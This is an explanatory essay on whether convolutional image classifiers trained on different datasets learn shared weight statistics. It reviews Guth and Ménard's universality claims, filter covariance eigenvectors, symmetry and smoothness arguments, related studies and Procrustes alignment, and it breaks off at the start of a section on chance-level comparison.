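# Do image classifiers trained on different datasets learn the same weights? The evidence for a universal neural code in vision

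## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Through most of the 2010s, the leading classifiers were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which are stacks of layers that each turn one set of number grids into another. A layer's weights determine what it does to its input. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them using many thousands of labelled pictures. Two networks that start from different random numbers, or train on different pictures, end up with different weights. Florentin Guth, of New York University and the Flatiron Institute, and Brice Ménard, of Johns Hopkins University, argue that the weights still have a good deal in common statistically, even though the individual numbers differ.

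Guth and Ménard made the argument in two short papers for workshops at machine-learning conferences, where researchers often present early work. In *On the Universality of Neural Codes in Vision* (2023), they reported that networks trained on different image classification datasets "learn similar weight summary statistics", and wrote that their results "reveal the existence of a universal neural code for natural images". A few months later, in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024), they wrote more cautiously that their results "suggest" a universal encoding. The shared features "appear to be universal", and only for a range of layers in one family of networks. The title also narrowed from "vision" to "CNNs". Guth was less cautious in the abstract of a talk with the same title as the second paper, which described a common set of universal features "even for deep layers".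 The 2024 paper's wording is the fairest version to test, since it comes with a full account of the experiments.

Guth and Ménard think a shared encoding explains why transfer learning works. Engineers have long used this method, in which they take a network trained for one job and retrain only its last few layers for another. If networks do share an encoding, Guth and Ménard add, designers could build it in before training instead of having each network learn it afresh.

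### What a convolutional layer computes

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers called input channels, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer turns these into a new set of grids, its output channels, which become the next layer's input.

The basic part of the layer is the spatial filter, a small k by k grid of weights that links one input channel to one output channel. The filter slides across the input, and at each position the layer multiplies each weight by the value underneath it and adds the products. For example, a 3 by 3 filter might have −1 in every cell of the left column, 0 in the middle column and 1 in the right column. On a uniformly grey patch, the products cancel and the sum is 0. On a patch with value 0 in the left and middle columns and 1 in the right column, the sum is 3. This filter detects vertical edges that are brighter on the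 right.

Each output channel has one such filter for every input channel, and the layer adds their results together. If $x_i(p)$ is the value of input channel $i$ at position $p$, and $\delta$ runs over the cells of the k by k grid, then output channel $o$ has the value

$$y_o(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{C_{\text{in}}} \sum_{\delta} W_{o,i,\delta}\; x_i(p+\delta).$$

The layer then applies a simple non-linear step to each value. The networks discussed here use the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a non-linear step, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer.

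The weight tensor $W$ has size $C_{\text{out}} \times C_{\text{in}} \times k \times k$, which is the number of output channels times the number of input channels times the number of cells in each filter. A layer with 64 input channels, 128 output channels and 3 by 3 filters has 8,192 spatial filters and 73,728 weights. The weights that feed one output channel make up one neuron, so this layer has 128 neurons. The double sum in the formula combines neighbouring pixels and channels in one operation, so it is hard to tell from the trained weights how much of the learning was about spatial patterns and how much was about combining channels. Guth and Ménard set out to remove this difficulty.

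The first layer's weights are the easiest to inspect. Its input channels are red, green and blue, so one can display each neuron's weights as a small colour picture. Guth and Ménard start from an old finding about these weights, which they credit to a 2012 paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. First-layer filters tend to become Gabor filters, which are patches of parallel light and dark stripes that fade towards the rim and respond to edges at a particular angle and scale. Gabor filters appear in a wide range of settings. This shows that learned weights recur in the first layer, which is the simplest, but it doesn't show whether they recur in deeper layers.

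### Training and the datasets

Guth and Ménard start training from random weights, each drawn independently from a uniform distribution. The network classifies a batch of pictures, the training program compares its answers with the correct labels, and an algorithm called stochastic gradient descent shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In their standard set-up, this repeats for 90 passes through the dataset. No step steers two runs towards the same weights. *A rainbow in deep network black boxes* (Guth, Ménard and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on which the universality work builds, describes the resulting puzzle, which is that every run produces different weights but the same performance.

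The pictures come from three standard collections. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, in a hundred classes. The version of ImageNet normally used for classification has about 1.3 million training photographs in a thousand classes, usually cropped to 224 by 224 pixels. Guth and Ménard also make smaller datasets from the first five classes of CIFAR-10 and from two random sets of ImageNet classes with no class in common. The two ImageNet subsets differ almost entirely in which objects they show.

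For most comparisons they shrink ImageNet to 32 by 32 pixels as well. The networks can then have the same number of layers, and units at the same depth take input from patches of the picture that are the same size. But shrinking an ImageNet photograph removes about 98% of its pixels and with them most of its fine texture.

"Natural images" thus has a fairly narrow meaning in this work. All three datasets consist of ordinary photographs, mostly of animals, vehicles and household objects, and their categories overlap. They include no medical scans, satellite images or drawings. Agreement between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet is therefore evidence about photographs of objects, and any broader claim needs a separate argument.

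### Encoding and representation

Guth and Ménard distinguish between representations and encodings, both of which can be compared between networks. A representation is the set of activations that a layer produces in response to an image, so it changes with each image. An encoding is what the network has learned from its training data, as held in the weights, and it is fixed once training ends.

Most earlier research compared representations, because researchers can show two networks the same pictures and check whether both treat the same pairs as alike. Neuroscientists can make a similar comparison using brain recordings. The UniReps Workshop, which accepted the first paper, also focused on representations. Its *Unifying Representations in Neural Models* (2023) asked when, how and why different neural models learn the same ones. Guth and Ménard asked whether a more basic similarity in the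 weights underlies the similarity in representations.

Comparing weights is a more demanding test than comparing activations, because similar activations do not require similar weights. Suppose two input channels carry equal values on every photograph. Neurons with weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) on those channels then give the same output for any photograph, so someone who recorded only their activations would call them identical. Their weights are different, however, and their outputs would differ on an artificial picture in which the two channels had different values.

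### Why raw weights do not match up

Subtracting one weight tensor from another fails as a way to compare two encodings, and two tiny networks can show why. Each network takes two input numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with no spatial grid. It passes them through two hidden neurons with a ReLU, then uses a second layer of weights to compute a weighted sum of the results.

Network A has the hidden neurons

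$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),$$

and the output $3h_1 + h_2$. Network B has the same two hidden neurons in the opposite order, so that its $h_1$ is ReLU$(x_2 - x_1)$ and its $h_2$ is ReLU$(x_1 - x_2)$, and its output is $h_1 + 3h_2$. For the input (5, 2), network A has hidden values (3, 0) and network B has (0, 3). Both return 9. For (2, 5) both return 3, and they agree on every other input as well. Yet the second-layer weights are (3, 1) in one and (1, 3) in the other.

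No order of the neurons in a layer suits the problem better than another. The random initialization determines the order, and a layer with 128 neurons has 128! possible orders, more than 10^215. Reordering is the simplest way for equivalent networks to look different. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (Saha, He and Khosla, 2026) lists both reorderings and rotations of the activation space as changes that hide an equivalence between models. A rotation replaces each neuron's activation with a mix of several, so the layer keeps the same information but no single neuron in one network matches a single neuron in the other.

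The first layer does not have this problem because its input axes are the image's colour channels and pixel positions, which mean the same thing in every network. From the second layer on, each input axis corresponds to a neuron in the previous layer, and what that neuron has learned to detect can differ between networks. Guth and Ménard describe these sets of axes as random bases and attribute much of neural networks' reputation as black boxes to this randomness. Before comparing channel weights, they therefore find the rotation that best maps one network's activations onto the other's, a step they call alignment.

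This problem affects only channels. The axes of a spatial filter are pixel offsets at every depth, so the upper left cell of a 3 by 3 filter in layer seven represents the same offset in any network. Researchers can therefore compare spatial patterns across networks without aligning them first.

### Covariance and eigenvectors

Guth and Ménard treat the neurons of a layer as a sample from a population and ask whether the neurons of two networks come from the same population, rather than pairing them up one by one. They use the weight covariance, a matrix that records how the neurons' weights vary together.

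A two-dimensional case shows what it contains. Take a layer with two input channels and four neurons, whose weights are (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). On each channel the weights average to zero. The variance on the first channel is the mean of the squares, (4 + 4 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 2.5, and the second channel gives the same. The covariance between the channels is the mean of the products, (4 + 4 − 1 − 1) / 4 = 1.5. The matrix is therefore

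$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If we plot the four neurons as points, they form a cloud that is longer along one diagonal than the other. The eigenvectors of $C$ are the axes of that cloud, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its axis. Here the eigenvectors point along (1, 1), with eigenvalue 4, and along (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1. So the neurons differ mainly in how strongly they respond to the sum of the two channels, and less in how they respond to the difference.

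Before training, the weights are independent random draws with equal variance, so they form a round cloud, apart from sampling noise. Training stretches this cloud, and the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are the directions in which the weights have moved most. These eigenvectors can therefore be used to summarize what the layer has learned.

The covariance also solves half of the ordering problem, because listing the four neurons in a different order leaves the matrix unchanged. But the matrix still depends on the order of the neurons in the previous layer. Suppose the two tiny networks each have many output neurons, with weights spread mostly along (3, 1) in network A and mostly along (1, 3) in network B. The leading eigenvectors then have a cosine similarity of 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction. Swapping the axes of one network raises the similarity to 1. Alignment has to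 perform that swap or, in a real network, the corresponding rotation.

The 2024 claim is that, after alignment, the leading eigenvectors of the weight covariances agree between networks trained on different sets of photographs. This is weaker than saying that the networks learn the same weights, because two samples from one population can have the same covariance with no members in common. The claim also covers only the directions, not the eigenvalues, so networks trained on different datasets could use the same directions to very different degrees.

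### Universal across what

"Universal" can mean at least four things. Networks may learn the same structure when they differ only in their random starting weights, when they are trained on different datasets, when they are trained for different tasks, or when they have different architectures. Evidence for one kind of universality does not transfer to the others.

Guth and Ménard test the effect of the starting point by training two networks on the same ImageNet pictures from different random initial weights. They use the similarity between these two networks as a ceiling, since networks trained on different pictures are unlikely to be more similar than networks trained on the same ones. The main claim depends on the comparison across datasets.

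Their test of different tasks covers only classification. They train some networks on the true labels and others on labels assigned at random, so that the second group can only memorise which label goes with which picture. They leave the comparison with image generation to future work.

The 2024 paper barely varies architecture. It opens by asking how far networks share an encoding "irrespective of their architecture and training dataset", but every network in it is of the VGG type, a plain stack of convolutional layers that Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman designed. The only design change it tests is the size of the spatial filters (3, 5 or 7 cells across), and that test bears only on the spatial patterns. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2024) covers vision networks with varied architectures and training objectives, but it compares their activations,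 which can match even when the weights differ.

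## The spatial patterns in learned filters

Guth and Ménard start with spatial filters because these need no alignment. They report that the filters vary along much the same few patterns across layers and across networks trained on different datasets.

### From filters to eigenvectors

Guth and Ménard treat each spatial filter in a layer as a separate sample and ignore which two channels it links. If $w_{o,i}$ is the list of the $k^2$ weights in the filter from input channel $i$ to output channel $o$, the spatial covariance is the average

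$$C_{\text{spatial}} = \frac{1}{C_{\text{out}}\,C_{\text{in}}} \sum_{o,i} w_{o,i}\, w_{o,i}^{\top}.$$

Strictly, computing a covariance also requires subtracting the average filter. The method comes from *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters* (Trockman, Willmott and Kolter, 2022), which found that treating that average as zero had little effect.

The result is a 9 by 9 matrix for 3 by 3 filters and a 49 by 49 matrix for 7 by 7 filters. Each entry measures how two cells in the filter vary together. For example, a large positive entry for the upper left and upper middle cells means filters with a high weight in one tend to have a high weight in the other.

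Diagonalising the matrix gives $k^2$ eigenvectors, each of which can be displayed as a $k \times k$ image. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, almost every filter in the layer is close to a weighted sum of the corresponding images.

Sampling noise is a minor problem here because a layer with 64 input and 128 output channels has 8,192 filters, plenty to estimate the 45 distinct entries of a 9 by 9 covariance matrix. But averaging over channels discards information. Two layers can have the same spatial covariance even if one applies all its edge filters to a single input channel and the other spreads them over every channel.

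### What Guth and Ménard found

Guth and Ménard first trained VGG-11, which has eight convolutional layers, on ImageNet. They used 7 by 7 filters to make any patterns easier to see. The individual filters looked smooth and repetitive. The leading eigenvectors of the layers' covariances formed the same set of patterns in every layer from the second on. The covariances differed mainly in their eigenvalues, so the layers used the same patterns in different proportions.

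Guth and Ménard repeated the analysis with 5 by 5 and 3 by 3 filters. Filters of different sizes have different numbers of cells, so their eigenvectors can't be compared number by number, but the researchers found a clear visual match.

The same patterns appeared in networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, all at 32 by 32 pixels, though they were noisier and covered a slightly smaller part of the grid. Because the images were so small, only the first six layers were relevant.

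The patterns also appeared, slightly distorted, when Guth and Ménard trained a network on full-size ImageNet pictures with random labels. They conclude that a network can learn its spatial patterns mostly without labels, although random labels affect channel weights very differently. The distortion is hard to explain because the run also differed from the standard one in other ways: it had no data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures, such as mirroring them) and no batch normalisation (a step that rescales each channel's activations), it lasted twice as long, and it used a higher learning rate.

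There were three exceptions to the general agreement:

- The first layer, which takes in the colour channels directly, had a different set of patterns.
- The patterns spread out slightly with depth.
- Neighbouring patterns in the ranking sometimes swapped places. This happened when their eigenvalues were similar, so a small change in either was enough to reverse the order.

Networks can share a set of patterns even if the ranks are swapped, and the spreading is small. A more serious limitation is that Guth and Ménard compared the spatial patterns by eye. They give no similarity score to support their claim that the patterns don't depend on filter size, dataset or task "to first order", and they show only the first nine eigenvectors for the larger filters.

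### How much symmetry and smoothness explain

The agreement would be less surprising if most of it followed from general properties of photographs. A short calculation gives a rough idea of how much of it might. Neither Guth and Ménard nor the other researchers discussed here make this calculation.

The eigenvectors of a 9 by 9 covariance matrix can vary in 36 independent angles. The first eigenvector can point in any direction in nine dimensions, which takes 8 angles to specify. The second must be perpendicular to the first, which leaves 7 angles, and so on, giving 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36.

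If each filter is as likely as its left-right and up-down mirror images, reflecting all the filters leaves their covariance unchanged. Each eigenvector must then either stay the same or change sign under each reflection, unless two eigenvalues are equal. In a row of three cells, patterns that stay the same have the form (a, b, a), with two free numbers, and patterns that change sign have the form (a, 0, −a), with one. A 3 by 3 grid combines a row with a column, so its patterns form four groups with 4, 2, 2 and 1 dimensions. No eigenvector can mix patterns from different groups. A group with $n$ dimensions has $n(n-1)/2$ free angles, so the total falls to 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 8.

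If quarter turns also leave the covariance unchanged, the group of four splits into three and one. The two groups of two must contain the same patterns, turned by 90 degrees. That leaves only 3 + 1 = 4 free angles. The same reasoning gives the counts for larger filters.

| Filter size | No symmetry | Reflections | Reflections and quarter turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 36 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 by 5 | 300 | 72 | 36 |
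| 7 by 7 | 1,176 | 288 | 144 |

For 3 by 3 filters, symmetry alone would produce most of the agreement. Two networks trained on unrelated data would still have rather similar eigenvectors if their filters were symmetric. For 7 by 7 filters, reflection symmetry leaves 288 angles undetermined, which is far too many for the patterns to match by accident. Something else must determine them, most likely smoothness, meaning that neighbouring weights tend to have similar values.

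A row of three cells shows the effect. Suppose each cell has variance 1, neighbouring cells have correlation 0.5, and the two end cells have correlation 0.25. The eigenvectors, up to scale, are (1, 1.19, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1.69, 1), with eigenvalues 1.84, 0.75 and 0.41. They amount to a blur, an edge detector and a comparison of the centre with its surroundings. Raising the correlations to 0.8 and 0.64 makes the row much smoother. The eigenvectors become (1, 1.07, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1.87, 1), with eigenvalues 2.50, 0.36 and 0.14. The eigenvectors barely change, but the third eigenvalue falls by almost two thirds. Guth and Ménard also found stable eigenvectors with changing eigenvalues.

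Learned filters should be smooth because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. Each training step changes a filter by a weighted sum of the input patches it is applied to, so neighbouring weights tend to change together. The labels affect how much each patch counts in the sum, but not the patches themselves. This would explain why training on random labels gives much the same patterns, at least in the early layers.

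Guth and Ménard do not test the assumption of symmetry. Left-right symmetry is plausible, since their standard training mirrors pictures at random. They did not mirror pictures in the random-label run, but photographs are roughly symmetric from left to right anyway. Symmetry under up-down flips and quarter turns is more doubtful, because the sky is usually above the ground. If the symmetry holds only approximately, the eigenvectors have somewhat more freedom than the table suggests, and the agreement is somewhat more informative.

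### The same patterns in other networks

Two years before Guth and Ménard's second paper, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) examined 3 by 3 filters on a much larger scale in *CNN Filter DB*. They collected 1.46 billion filters from 647 networks, covering 71 training datasets and 11 kinds of task. They trained some of these networks themselves, on simple datasets such as CIFAR-10, and took the others from public sources. They divided each filter by its largest weight, so that filters with large weights would not dominate, and then used principal component analysis, which finds the eigenvectors of the covariance.

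The eigenvectors were often similar across tasks, types of image and depths, though the share of variance along each one differed a good deal, sometimes enough to change their order. The similarity matches Guth and Ménard's result and extends it to many more architectures. But by the calculation above, 3 by 3 filters don't leave much room for the patterns to differ.

Gavrikov and Keuper also measured how differently two networks use the patterns. Their measure, drift, compares the distributions of filters along each eigenvector and is 0 when the distributions are identical. The starting weights made very little difference for ResNet-9, a small network. Retraining it on CIFAR-10 from new random weights gave a drift below 0.0006. Differences across all pairs of networks in the collection were much larger, with an average drift of 0.90 along the first eigenvector.

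The largest outliers were the filters of GAN discriminators, networks trained to tell real images from generated ones. These filters looked almost random at the end of training. Networks trained on medical images also stood out, but Gavrikov and Keuper trace this to layers full of near-zero filters, not to new patterns. For networks trained on computer-generated fractals, the eigenvectors would have a different order, and Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that the usual patterns may not suit these networks at all. If so, the patterns depend on the statistics of the training images as well as on how convolutional networks learn.

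The collection is less varied than one might expect from its size. More than half of the networks are ImageNet classifiers, and many of the others contain a part that was first trained as a classifier.

Larger filters are a better test because symmetry constrains them less. Trockman and colleagues studied filters of up to 15 by 15 cells in ConvMixer and ConvNeXt, two newer designs that split a convolutional layer into two steps. A depthwise step applies one spatial filter to each channel separately, and a pointwise step then mixes the channels at each pixel. This separation makes the spatial filters easier to study on their own.

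Trockman and colleagues computed the covariance of the filters in a trained network, then initialized a new network with random filters that had the same covariance. This usually worked better than the standard random initialization, even when the two networks were quite different. For a network with 256 channels per layer, covariances from a 32-channel network worked better than those from another 256-channel network. For a 32-layer network, covariances from an 8-layer network worked best of those they tried. Covariances from ImageNet networks further improved results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Because a covariance includes eigenvalues as well as eigenvectors, these results suggest that networks of one design share both the spatial patterns in their filters and how much the filters vary along each pattern.

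They also found that they could write down a suitable covariance without training anything:

$$\Sigma = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,M \odot (N - S) + S \odot N\,\right],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. All three matrices come from a bell-shaped bump. $N$ makes nearby cells vary together, $M$ gives the cells near the centre more variance, and $S$ is a fixed bump at the centre of the filter. The only free quantity is the width of the bump. It grows with depth, which fits the spreading that Guth and Ménard saw, and three constants set its growth for the whole network.

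This formula has all the symmetries in the calculation above, and it makes the filters smooth. Its success with large filters is the best evidence that symmetry and smoothness account for most of what networks learn about spatial patterns. It worked poorly for 3 by 3 filters, which Trockman and colleagues believe have a fundamentally different structure, but Guth and Ménard recognised the same eigenvectors at all three sizes. Both can be right, because a covariance can have these eigenvectors but different eigenvalues from those the formula gives.

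In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2025), Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues make the stronger claim that depthwise filters converge on general-purpose sets regardless of dataset, task or architecture. Later that year, they reduced these sets to eight filters in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*.

To find the eight, they gathered 7 by 7 filters from public networks and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to describe each filter by a single number. They generated 50 candidate filters from evenly spaced values of that number. They then replaced every filter $f$ in a trained network with the closest match of the form $a f' + b$, where $f'$ is one of the candidates, and removed candidates one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy the least. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about eight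 were left. A second search around the best candidates produced the final set.

Replacing all 49,632 filters in ConvNeXtV2 Huge, the largest network they tested, with scaled and shifted copies of these eight lowered ImageNet accuracy from 86.3% to 82.8% without retraining. In the smaller ConvNeXtV2 Tiny, on which they had run the search, accuracy fell from 83.0% to 76.7%. The eight filters also worked in HorNet, a different design, where accuracy in the larger of two versions fell from 83.5% to 78.1%. With eight random filters, the accuracy of the ConvNeXtV2 networks fell to about 0.1%, the same as guessing among a thousand classes.

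The eight filters resemble Gaussians (bell-shaped blurs), differences between two Gaussians, and Gaussian derivatives (edge detectors). *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) relates them to scale-space theory, the mathematics of describing an image at different levels of blur. One would also expect similar patterns from smooth, symmetric statistics.

Babaiee and colleagues report that the filters themselves cluster around a few shapes. This goes beyond shared eigenvectors, since filters could lie anywhere in the space that the eigenvectors span. The test with eight random filters shows that a trained network depends on the filters it has, because its channel mixing developed around them, but it can't show that the network needed those filters in the first place.

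### Networks with frozen spatial filters

Researchers can test whether networks need particular spatial filters by fixing the filters before training and letting the network learn only how to mix channels. Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025) did this with random filters in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*. They split the layers of ResNets, a widely used family of CNNs, into a depthwise step (spatial filtering) and a pointwise step (channel mixing). They trained some networks in full, some with only the channel mixing learned, and some with only the spatial filters learned.

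On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the networks that learned only channel mixing performed nearly as well as the fully trained ones, and the gap closed as the networks became wider. Those that learned only spatial filters did far worse. The results also held for ConvMixer.

*Structured Initialization for Attention in Vision Transformers* (2024) offers an explanation. Any 3 by 3 filter can be written as a weighted sum of nine linearly independent 3 by 3 filters. If several channels carry similar signals and each has a different random filter, the channel mixing can supply the weights for that sum. A wider network has more channels to combine, which is consistent with the gap closing as width increases.

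This argument doesn't fully explain why accuracy dropped sharply when Cazenavette and colleagues gave every channel the same nine random filters. Nine random 3 by 3 filters are almost certain to be linearly independent, so in principle weighted sums of them can produce any 3 by 3 filter. The right sums are probably hard to find during training when the filters overlap heavily. Cazenavette and colleagues attribute the drop to correlated filters covering the same range of spatial frequencies.

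Random filters also seem to reduce accuracy more than "close" suggests, at least when the filters are large. Trockman and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet for 50 passes, with the filters either frozen or free to change. The table shows the accuracy of four of these networks. The last column gives the accuracy with filters drawn from the closed-form covariance, in the better of two settings.

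| Network | Trained filters, standard start | Frozen filters, standard random | Frozen filters, closed-form covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 76.0% | 64.2% | 75.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Atto | 70.0% | 51.4% | 64.5% |
| ConvMixer, 512 channels, 12 layers | 67.0% | 60.5% | 64.4% |
| ConvMixer, 1,024 channels, 32 layers | 72.2% | 64.9% | 73.1% |

Standard random filters lowered accuracy by 6 to 19 percentage points. Drawing the filters from the right covariance recovered more than half of that loss in every case, and more than all of it in the deepest network. So networks can learn to work around unsuitable filters, but they do better when the filters have the usual spatial statistics. The exact filters matter much less, since these were drawn at random and never trained on images.

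Babaiee and colleagues ran a similar test with filters from other trained networks. They divided ImageNet into natural and man-made objects and trained a ConvNeXt-Tiny on the man-made ones. They then copied its depthwise filters into a new network, froze them, and trained the rest of that network on the natural objects. Accuracy was 86.9%, the same as for a network that learned its own filters. Shuffling the filters across layers lowered accuracy only to 86.2%. Accuracy was again 86.9% when they used only the filters from the first three layers and repeated them through the rest of the network. This agrees with Guth and Ménard's finding that the spatial patterns barely change with depth.

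In another experiment, the researchers moved filters between networks trained on six smaller datasets, which included sketches, food, flowers and pets. Filters from larger datasets generally worked better, regardless of how different the subject matter was. This suggests that networks learn the same patterns from small datasets, but less accurately. This result would be harder to explain if each kind of image needed its own patterns.

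Transferring the channel weights as well changes the result. An ordinary ResNet-50, in which each convolutional layer's weights combine space and channels, kept 92.5% of its usual accuracy on natural objects when all its convolutional layers were frozen after training on man-made ones. Smaller ResNets kept less. The network designs differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the channel weights hold more of what is specific to a dataset than the spatial patterns do.

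Guth and Ménard use the shared patterns to isolate those channel weights. Each layer of their factorised network first applies ten frozen filters to every input channel. These are the first five spatial eigenvectors, $f_1$ to $f_5$, and their negatives, $-f_1$ to $-f_5$. A ReLU follows, and then a pointwise step with learned weights mixes the channels. The negatives are included because the ReLU replaces negative values with 0. If $f_1$ gives −3 at some position, that value is lost, but $-f_1$ gives 3, which passes through. The pointwise step can then recover the −3 by subtracting the second output from the first.

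The ReLU between the frozen filters and the channel mixing also makes the separation between space and channels cleaner. Without it, the mixing could directly add the filters together into new spatial filters, as in the explanation for Cazenavette and colleagues' result.

With this design, a layer with 64 input and 128 output channels has 128 × 640 = 81,920 learned weights, slightly more than the 73,728 in an ordinary layer with 3 by 3 filters. The advantage is that every learned weight in the convolutional layers concerns channels.

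Guth and Ménard write that the factorised network recovers "most of the network performance", but they give no accuracy figure. The closest figures come from Trockman and colleagues, who used other network designs with a different random filter on each channel. Guth and Ménard also don't report a factorised network that uses ten random filters instead of the eigenvectors, so it is unclear how much the choice of patterns contributes. Cazenavette and colleagues' result with nine shared random filters suggests that it contributes a good deal.

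Guth and Ménard compare channel weights across datasets and labels only in factorised networks. These networks have identical spatial filters from the start, so the comparisons don't show whether ordinary networks, which learn spatial patterns and channel mixing together, would agree as closely.

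## How the channel weights of two networks are compared

In Guth and Ménard's factorised networks, each neuron in a layer with 64 input channels has 640 weights, so it is a point in 640 dimensions, and a layer of 128 neurons is a cloud of 128 points. When two networks are compared, their clouds are in different coordinates, so Guth and Ménard align them. Each cloud also has few points for so many dimensions, and they reduce this problem by correcting the eigenvalues. They then measure how much the two clouds overlap and rescale the result so that 0 is the overlap expected by chance.

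### Aligning the activations

Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of activations that enter a layer of the first network when it receives image $x$, and let $\phi'(x)$ be the corresponding list in the second network. To align them, Guth and Ménard find the matrix $A$ that solves

$$\min_{A^{\top}A = I}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\lVert A\phi(x) - \phi'(x)\rVert^2\,\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over images. The condition $A^{\top}A = I$ means that $A$ is orthogonal: it performs a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, and changes no lengths or angles. Reordering the channels is a special case.

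Only rotations are allowed because separately trained networks tend to agree on which images are alike. For most pairs of images, the dot product of $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(y)$ is close to that of $\phi'(x)$ and $\phi'(y)$. If the dot products were equal for every pair, the two sets of activations could differ only by an orthogonal matrix. An unrestricted matrix would fit better because it could also stretch some directions and shrink others, but this could hide real differences between the networks.

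Statisticians call this the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Guth and colleagues note that neuroscientists have used the same rotation to match brain scans from different people, and linguists to match word lists from different languages. It has an exact solution. Because $A$ leaves lengths unchanged, expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\phi\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert\phi'\rVert^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'^{\top}A\phi\big],$$

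and only the last term depends on $A$. Let $M = \mathbb{E}[\phi'(x)\phi(x)^{\top}]$, the table of average products between the second network's activations and the first's. A singular value decomposition writes this table as $M = USV^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $S$ is diagonal, with non-negative entries known as singular values. The average in the last term then equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $S\,U^{\top}AV$. Since $U^{\top}AV$ is orthogonal, none of its entries can exceed 1, so the trace is largest when this matrix is the identity. That happens when $A = UV^{\top}$.

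A case with two channels and two images shows the calculation. Suppose the first network's activations are (2, 0) for one image and (0, 1) for the other, and the second network's are (1.2, 1.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). Negative values are possible here because the factorised network applies batch normalisation after the ReLU. Averaging the products over the two images gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & -0.4 \\ 1.6 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

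The first factor is $U$, the second is $S$, and $V$ is the identity, so $A = U$. This matrix rotates the plane by about 53 degrees and maps the first network's activations exactly onto the second's.

The same matrix tells us which neurons are equivalent. A neuron $w$ in the first network and a neuron $w'$ in the second do the same job if they return the same value for every image. Replacing $\phi'(x)$ with $A\phi(x)$, the second neuron's value is

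$$\langle w', \phi'(x)\rangle \approx \langle w', A\phi(x)\rangle = \langle A^{\top}w', \phi(x)\rangle.$$

This matches $\langle w, \phi(x)\rangle$ if $w \approx A^{\top}w'$, which is the same as $w' \approx Aw$.

In the example, a neuron with weights (1, 2) in the first network returns 2 for both images. Its equivalent in the second network is $A(1, 2) = (-1, 2)$, which also returns 2 for both. Copying the weights (1, 2) to the second network unchanged would give 4.4 and 0.4. Rotating all of a layer's neurons this way turns their covariance $C$ into $ACA^{\top}$, which can be compared directly with the second network's covariance.

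Bonner Lab's *Comparing latent dimensions of representations and weights* (2023), a tutorial with code, carries out these steps on small networks. In a convolutional layer, the code treats every position in an image as a separate sample, so $A$ mixes channels but not positions. One CIFAR-10 image provides 196 samples after the first layer of the tutorial's CNN. The tutorial also aligned two networks without convolutions, trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images from different random initial weights. Alignment explained 92.2% of the variance in the first hidden layer and 87.5% in the second. These figures may be a little high, since the code computed them on the same images it used to find $A$.

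Guth and colleagues avoided that problem by finding $A$ on training images and measuring the remaining error on test images. The error mostly fell as the networks became wider. But in the last few layers of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the error was still about as large as the activations at the greatest width they tried. The rule $w' \approx Aw$ is of little use in such a layer, because it depends on $A\phi(x)$ being close to $\phi'(x)$. When two networks show little similarity in a late layer, they may combine the same information in different ways, or $A$ may not have aligned the layer's inputs closely enough to compare the weights.

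### Which images the alignment uses

Guth and Ménard do not say which images they used to find $A$ when the two networks had different training sets. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and another trained on ImageNet, they could have used either dataset or a mixture of the two. We can't infer their choice from the images used by Guth and colleagues or Bonner Lab, because each group compared networks trained on the same dataset.

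The choice of alignment images could affect the result. Suppose both networks have a direction in their activations that varies mainly between pictures with ships and pictures without. If the alignment images contain no ships, the activations barely vary along that direction, the matching singular value is close to zero, and the images barely constrain where $A$ sends it. Poorly chosen images would therefore tend to make two networks look less alike than they are, especially in deeper layers, whose activations depend more on what a picture shows.

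The choice seems unlikely to create agreement where there is none. Guth and Ménard find $A$ from the activations entering a layer, without using the weights they later compare. The risk of fitting noise is also small. A rotation in 640 dimensions has 204,480 free angles, but the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with many positions each, supply far more data points. However, the weights and activations are not entirely independent. Guth and colleagues found that a layer's leading weight directions lie largely among the directions in which its input varies most, so aligning the inputs of two layers should also partly align their weights.

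### Removing the effect of chance

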